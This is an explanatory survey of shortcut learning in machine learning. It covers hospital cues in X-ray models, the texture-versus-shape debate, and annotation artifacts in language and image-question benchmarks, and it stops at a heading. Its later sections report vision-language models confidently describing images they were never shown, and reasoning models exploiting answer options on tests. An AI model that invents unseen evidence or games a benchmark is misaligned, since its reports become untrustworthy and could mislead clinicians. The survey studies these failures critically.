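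Sourget and colleagues looked for shortcuts by hiding the part of the image that doctors need, rather than by moving the model to another hospital. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A network trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs, and 0.47 when they left only the lungs visible.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a blacked-out lung still shows its outline, which may carry information about the disease. The network scored 0.91 when given everything inside a rectangle around the lungs, so the precise outline may also have cut away useful tissue near them.

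A stricter test removed that entire rectangle from the training and test images. Networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs or the rectangle removed found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. On whole X-rays from NIH, the networks trained without the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 for five conditions, so most of what they had learned did not carry over. A network trained on whole images did better on the NIH X-rays, with AUCs of 0.72 for fluid and 0.62 for pneumonia.

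Retinal photographs gave a different result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. As one would hope, networks did better when Sourget and colleagues left only the disc (AUC 0.78) than when they removed a rectangle containing it (AUC 0.44). But when the researchers enlarged the visible area in the images of only one class, the disc-only network's AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so a network can use the right part of an image and still rely on the wrong property of it.

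### Removing one cue may leave others

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, described the predictions as surprisingly accurate in its article *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The networks relied on traces of the clinic and its X-ray equipment. If people near one clinic drink more beer than people near another, recognising the clinic helps to predict beer drinking, just as recognising the hospital helped to predict pneumonia.

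Attempts to remove these cues had little success. When the researchers stopped a network from using one, it began using another. The shortcut was easy to suspect because an image of a knee clearly shouldn't reveal whether someone drinks beer. The same cues could support a more plausible medical claim, which would attract less scrutiny.

Models may also use a patient's sex, age or race as a shortcut. In a 2024 study that Trafton describes, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. Most of the models were more accurate for some groups of patients than for others. The gaps were larger in models that were better at predicting patients' demographic traits from the image. This suggests that the models used those traits as shortcuts, but does not prove it, because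 a model can encode a trait without using it for the diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One focused training on the group for which the model performed worst, and the other tried to remove demographic information from what the model used. Both reduced the gaps on new patients from the Boston hospital with little loss of overall accuracy. On five datasets from other hospitals, overall accuracy stayed high, but some models again showed large gaps.

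The likely reason is that balancing a model's errors for one hospital's mix of patients, diseases and machines need not balance them for a different mix. Removing demographic information depends less on the mix, and it held up slightly better. Gaps between groups can also differ in direction. In Leeds, Harkness and colleagues' models missed more cases among women than among men, but fewer among Black and Asian patients than among white patients. Cropping the images to the lungs did not remove these differences.

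Zhang advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train on their own data when they have enough. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried retraining on a small scale with the model that had scored 0.38. They used 80 COVID-19 images from one new source and 80 pneumonia images from another, and the model's accuracy on those two sources improved. But the images of each disease again came from a different source, so the model may just have learned to tell the new sources apart. The researchers used heat maps to check whether it now relied on the lungs, but the results were inconclusive.

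## Image classifiers: texture or shape

A classifier can use at least two kinds of cue to recognize an everyday object in a photograph, the object's shape and its texture. Shape here means the contours that describe the object's form, including edges inside its outline. Texture means a pattern that stays much the same across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Cat fur and cat outlines nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so a network could score well using either. Most people would call shape the intended rule, which makes texture a possible shortcut. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether networks use shape or texture, and much of the argument is about how to test this.

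### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested convolutional networks on images with the texture removed. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings that showed only edges. But a network trained on photographs may fail on any image that looks very unlike a photograph, whether it normally relies on shape or texture. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in which the shape matched one class and the texture another, a design known as cue conflict.

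An algorithm called style transfer repainted one picture with the surface of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, all of which the four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

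A network makes a shape decision when it picks the category of the outline and a texture decision when it picks the category of the surface. If it makes 15 shape decisions and 45 texture decisions on 100 images, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 40 answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant, indri and black swan. This tendency to classify images by texture rather than shape is called texture bias.

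Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the same design can learn to favor either texture or shape, depending on its training images. This network was also more robust to almost every kind of distortion except blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one brought accuracy to 76.7%.

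Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network learn whole shapes, because small patches are often enough to classify them. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs. The same architecture, trained and tested on the repainted images, reached 10%.

### Faults in the test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports three faults in the cue-conflict design. Style transfer carried over colour and pieces of outline along with texture, so a boat with "chair texture" contained recognisable bits of chair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

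The background considerably affects how strongly a model favours shape over texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake showed in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) that all the models they tested favoured shape once the background texture was removed. The preference persisted when they changed the size and position of the shapes, but was weaker with novel stimuli. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, also found that masking the background raised shape bias across 86 models. For an ordinary network, masking raised the score about as much as retraining on repainted images did, although masking does not change the network.

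The icons are probably a smaller problem. The instructions were neutral, and icons alone seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 96% and 22%.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the formula for shape bias as well as the images. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rise in the score may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at recognising textures.

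The score also depends on which labels count as answers. When Kim and colleagues accepted any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, the outputs of convolutional networks matched the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When they counted only the benchmark's own categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, the formula applied to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

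People also had trouble with the images, especially the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, volunteers scored 0.73 when naming the shapes and 0.29 when naming the textures. People may have favoured shape partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed a different test, cue suppression, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy the model keeps. They used 800 images from the same 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people did the same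 task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
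| ConvNeXt (newer convolutional design) | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with most of the texture removed, but only 28% after shuffling the images finely enough to break up local contours. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Training the same architecture with newer methods raised the 28% to 62%, so the weakness is not built into convolutional networks.

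Some of these figures depend on details of the method. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it a probability above 0.5. When the researchers counted the model's top answer whatever its probability, the 28% became 36%. Shuffling also leaves visible lines where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the lines of an 8-by-8 grid over intact images. This cut the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, while actual shuffling cut it to 7%, so the lines explain only part of the loss. Some newer training recipes blank out parts of the training images, and the resulting models may do better on shuffled images partly because they were trained on damaged ones.

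#### The choice of images

A ResNet-50 had classified all but a few of the 800 images with high confidence, and the researchers added the rest, which showed airplanes, knives and ovens, by hand. An image that a network classifies confidently probably contains several strong cues, so the network can still classify it correctly when one is removed. This would make every cue look less necessary than it is in a typical photograph.

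Burgert and colleagues also ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

The ranking of the two cues therefore does not depend on the choice of images, but smoothing texture now reduces accuracy by 38% instead of 20%. Some of that increase must come from the harder task, since telling one breed of dog from another takes more detail than telling a dog from a truck. Still, the network needs texture, since it loses more than a third of its accuracy without it.

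#### Equal amounts of damage

A larger drop in accuracy can mean that the network depends more on a cue, or that the alteration destroyed more of the image. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing alterations that do equal damage. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, taken without any of the networks under test. They then calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

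damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring images and disrupted shape by warping them as if they were printed on rubber, each at many strengths. At equal damage (0.4, for example, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.2), all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

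The reversal may not come from the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Even without matching, four of the five networks in their results for one blur and one warp did worse under the blur. Blur removes fine contours along with surface detail, and Burgert and colleagues had found that it preserves edges less well than their own filter. Warping, unlike shuffling, keeps neighbouring parts joined. A network that depended on small, sharp contours could therefore do badly under blur and fairly well under warping.

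The result also depends on the measurements J is based on. If they overstate the damage done by warping, each warp is compared with a blur that actually does more damage. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but say their conclusions still depend on the alterations and measurements they chose.

### Preference, reliance and encoding

Cue conflict and cue suppression can give different results for the same network, and both can be correct. A network can always follow texture when the two cues conflict and still classify images correctly from either cue alone. Suppose a network adds up points for each category and picks the one with the most. Texture gives 3 points to the category it indicates, and shape gives 2. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" always beats "cat" by 3 to 2, so the shape bias is 0%. If the texture is removed from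 an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and no other category has any, so the answer stays correct. It also stays correct if the shape is removed and the texture remains.

Cue-conflict tests therefore measure preference, meaning which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture disagree. Suppression tests measure reliance, meaning how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. Preference matters to someone who expects the surfaces of objects to change, as when a car gets an unusual paint job, while reliance matters to someone who expects blurred images, in which texture is missing but not misleading.

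A network may also encode a cue that has little effect on its answers. A cue is encoded if someone can recover it from the network's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, as evidence that shape can remain in a network's intermediate layers even when texture determines the output. Retraining the final layers might be enough to make such a network rely on shape, whereas a network that never encoded shape would have to learn it from scratch.

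Kim and colleagues' benchmark measures how well a model recognises shape and texture when each appears alone. It contains 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. For each image, a model scores 1 if the correct label is its first choice out of all the ImageNet labels, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Texture preference is the average score for textures divided by the sum of the average scores for textures and shapes.

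On this benchmark, ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A value of 0.49 means the network recognises isolated shapes and textures about equally well. This is consistent with the finding that it favours texture when both are present, because the images in this benchmark never put the two in conflict.

### Local contours and whole shapes

A network can use the contours of an ear and a paw without encoding how the parts fit together. Ali Kayyam argues in *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that most evidence for shape bias reflects such fragments rather than global shape. Burgert and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their standard ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. Their coarse shuffle cannot show whether a network uses global shape, because people kept 97% of their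 accuracy under it, and a ninth of a photograph is often large enough to contain a recognisable part.

Kayyam's slides, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), describe an experiment that trained networks on tiny images of striped squares and dotted circles, which could be told apart by either texture or shape. In a cue-conflict test, which swapped the pairings, the networks' answers followed texture. In a suppression test, they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes the bias to the architecture of convolutional networks, which start from small neighbourhoods of pixels and discard some information about position.

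The experiment is better evidence for a texture preference than for this explanation of it. A network with no convolutions also had higher accuracy on texture alone, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Geirhos and colleagues' retraining experiment is further evidence that the training images matter. Kayyam replies that such retraining changes a network's behaviour but not its underlying mechanism.

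Doshi and colleagues found some support for that reply with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only counts them cannot get both right. The test has 72 pairs from nine categories, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

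ResNet-50 succeeded on 12 of the 72 pairs, or 17%. Retraining on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Networks limited to small patches scored 1% to 6%, so models probably can't solve the anagrams from the seams between pieces.

The researchers also compared the networks' internal responses to different images. In ResNet-50, responses to two pictures made from the same pieces were more alike than responses to two pictures of the same animal, all the way through the final layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, responses to pictures of the same animal were more alike by the later layers. ResNet-50 therefore seems to encode whole shape weakly, rather than encoding it well but giving texture more weight in the final classification.

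Silhouettes remain difficult even for recent models. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were plain black silhouettes, some were patches of texture such as fur, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed the large outline. When only the silhouette identified the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions. The old objection still applies, however, because silhouettes look very unlike the photographs most networks train on.

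Silhouettes also leave out inner contours, shading and shadows. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that these cues convey shape too, especially when an object appears from an unusual angle. They made 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. They conclude that the cues affect people and networks differently, so a comparison based on outlines alone may misjudge how much the two differ.

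### Transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others, which could help it combine distant parts into a whole. This design does not guarantee a high score, however. In Burgert and colleagues' table, the plain transformer kept 64% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods. On the anagrams, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 17 of the 72 pairs, only five more than ResNet-50.

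SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, solved 56 pairs (78%). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it scored 75.0% and the label-trained transformer scored 76.4%. Anyone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the label-trained transformer, which was far worse at recognising whole shapes.

Models trained on captions also did well in other tests. CLIP matched people most closely in the suppression experiment, and Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version of OpenCLIP they tested. DINOv2 did well too, although it learns from images without labels or captions. It solved 44 of the anagrams and preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' benchmark. Both kinds of model usually train on far more images than ImageNet contains, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

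Exchanging information between distant parts of an image seems to matter. The anagram score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with its nearest neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the neighbours and left only distant patches. Across the 86 models, those with higher anagram scores also relied more on the object and less on the background (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for ordinary shape bias). Neither correlation shows that learning whole shapes causes a model to ignore backgrounds, since better models may do better on both tests.

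### Where texture is the better cue

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression test with ResNet-50s trained on medical and satellite images. The medical models stood out for losing accuracy when colour was removed. Stains and skin tones help with diagnosis in these images. Smoothing texture reduced the satellite models' accuracy much more than the others'. Texture is a sensible way to recognise a wheat field, for example, because the field has no standard outline.

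## Language and image-question benchmarks that can be answered from artifacts

Many cues in language benchmarks come from the people who wrote the test items, whereas those in photographs and X-rays mostly come from cameras, scanners and the places where objects tend to appear. An annotation artifact is a pattern that writing or labelling leaves in a dataset, such as a word that writers tend to use when the correct answer is "false".

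### Clues in the second sentence

Researchers have studied artifacts most closely in natural language inference, the task used in the MNLI and SNLI benchmarks. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). To build SNLI, its designers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

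Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers wrote their sentences in habitual ways. Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, so words such as "no" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. For example, the sentence contradicting a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks said that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailed sentences, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors".

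A partial-input test measures how well a model can answer from such clues alone. Researchers remove a part of the input that the intended rule needs, train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples with the same part removed. For sentence pairs, they usually remove the premise. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so without it the model should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

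Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Given only the hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but did no better on the other four. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%.

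Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test into easy examples, which their word-counting classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is evidence that the models rely on them to some extent, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, so the best model must have used the premise a good deal too.

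### Tests that break the cue

HANS, the test on which the BERT runs described earlier varied widely, checks whether a model relies on the words that two sentences share. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the test, which is built around three rules of thumb that each accept some hypotheses that do not follow from the premise. The last column of the table shows how often each rule agrees with the label on the MNLI training pairs it applies to.

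| The hypothesis follows if it is | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 89% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 95% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 95% |

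Half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS are conflicting examples like these. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older designs, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right on the aligned pairs but mostly scored below 10% on the conflicting ones, where guessing would give 50%. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on aligned pairs (75%) and conflicting ones (77%), so the rules of thumb probably do not explain the workers' mistakes.

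The cause seems to lie more in the training data than in the models. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the models generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MNLI did not fall. In one experiment, however, the hypothesis never followed from the premise in the added pairs with passive premises. BERT then got every passive pair wrong when the hypothesis did follow, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "does not follow".

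Niven and Kao (2019) broke the link between a cue and the right answer more completely in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their task, a model reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two assumptions connects them. One claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people untrained in the task.

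Given only the two assumptions, with neither claim nor reason, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the examples, it appeared in only one of the assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. Someone who followed this cue and guessed elsewhere would score

0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% = 57%

BERT must therefore have found other cues as well. To cancel them all, Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the opposite claim, which makes the other assumption the right one. Every pair of assumptions then appears twice with opposite answers, so any model that reads only the assumptions scores exactly 50%. BERT, given the whole argument, averaged 50.4% and scored at most 53.3%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The original dataset had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is weak evidence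 of what BERT could have learned from a larger and better balanced one.

Both tests exposed shortcuts in models that had learned their task from a single dataset. Current general-purpose language models learn from far more varied text and would very probably get the sentences about doctors and actors right. But many of the benchmarks researchers now use to compare these models also contain artifacts.

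### Multiple choice without the question

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a tester can hide the question and show only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) did this with language models that had seen only a few solved examples. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better.

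A model could choose the right option without seeing the question in two ways. It might use differences in style, such as the right option being longer or more carefully qualified than the others. Or it might infer the question from the options. For example, the options Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, Michael Collins and Alan Shepard suggest that the question is about the first person on the Moon. Inferring the question takes real knowledge, but the model still earns marks that were meant for answering it.

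Newer models vary widely in how well they can answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test of this on 400 legal questions that had already passed a filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 52.4% right, while DeepSeek R1 got 23.1%, no better than guessing. Both models reason at length, so the reasoning does not explain GPT-5.6's success. A filter built with one model may leave cues that a later model can use.

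Answer options also help models that are given the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than when they answered freely. Some of that gain comes from ordinary exam technique, such as ruling out an impossible answer, but users seldom supply options with their questions.

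*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends leaving out the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second language model checks it against the correct one. On two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, this method agreed with human graders better than multiple choice did, and it changed the rankings of several models.

### Image questions without the image

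The corresponding test for models that answer questions about pictures is to leave out the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first asked models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching an image or telling the models it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

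Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model was never given. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read out a car's number plate when there was no image. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from missing medical images leaned towards serious disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer, so a failed upload that nobody notices could lead to a false diagnosis of a serious illness.

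They then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. These figures include correct guesses. For example, the version of VQA-RAD tested, a set of radiology questions, has only yes-or-no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images could guess at random without them and still keep about two thirds of its accuracy.

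#### The model that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also ran a classic partial-input test. They used Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest public benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, including some more than a hundred times its size, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

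The wording of ReXVQA's questions and options predicts the answers well enough for the small model to outscore radiologists who look at the images, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray. The small model was also trained on the benchmark's own questions, while the radiologists had not practised on them, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better at interpreting X-rays than they are.

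#### Told to guess, or left to assume

Benchmark designers often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Studies that show a model only the answer options can also disclose what is missing. For example, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) uses a prompt stating that the model has no access to the question and should use any strategy necessary.

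Telling a model to guess without the image may underestimate how well it can score on a benchmark without seeing the images. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, silent removal gave higher scores in 23 subjects and lower scores in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it knows it is guessing. The model might also become more cautious when told that something is missing. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

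#### A filter for the questions

B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, has three main steps:

1. Run every model under comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them got right.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

It deleted 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and 77% in MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The table gives accuracy before and after the deletions. The percentages for accuracy without images were calculated from the reported counts of correct answers.

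| Benchmark, with score for guessing | Model | No images | Images, all questions | Images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
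| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, a model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. In these figures, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, because its accuracy more than doubled with images on both medical and microscope questions.

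Luck alone could account for much of what the filter removed, so the deletions do not mean that three quarters of the questions can be answered from artifacts. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)³ of the questions, or 49%. With four options the figure is 58%.

The second- and third-place models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, by margins of about 5 and 10 questions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

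#### Microsoft's stress tests

A year earlier, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft had found a similar pattern in medical exams. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), they tested six models on picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

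Many such questions describe the patient in words, so a doctor could answer some of them without the image too. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. Those refusals count as errors, although a careful doctor would also refuse.

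Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's text-only score to 32.0%, so part of its advantage may have come from the position of the correct answer. Shuffling did not lower its score when the image was included.

### Does a model that sees everything still use the cue?

A high partial-input score shows that a benchmark contains clues, but a model that receives the complete example may not need them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on sentence pairs using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on SNLI. The model scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only one.

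Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 test examples in which a model could get the right label from clues in the hypothesis alone, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and score near zero. RoBERTa averaged 73%. Its accuracy was lowest (42%) on pairs changed from neutral to entailment and highest (90%) on pairs changed from contradiction to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the rest of the input, but does not prove that they are.

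Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They replaced the premise with one from a random example, which nearly always makes the pair unrelated, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, the results depended mainly on the dataset, and some models relied on the clues. When GPT-3's prompt contained more solved examples, its test accuracy rose, but it changed its answer less often.

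A low partial-input score does not clear a benchmark either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with a dataset that has one code word in each sentence:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise contains C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
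| Premise contains E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so a model given only one of the sentences can do no better than guess. With both sentences, a model can score 100% from the code words alone, without understanding either sentence. Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. Adding only the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model's input raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", the model correctly predicted "contradiction", probably because children in photographs usually smile at cameras.

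#### Applying the objection to MIRAGE

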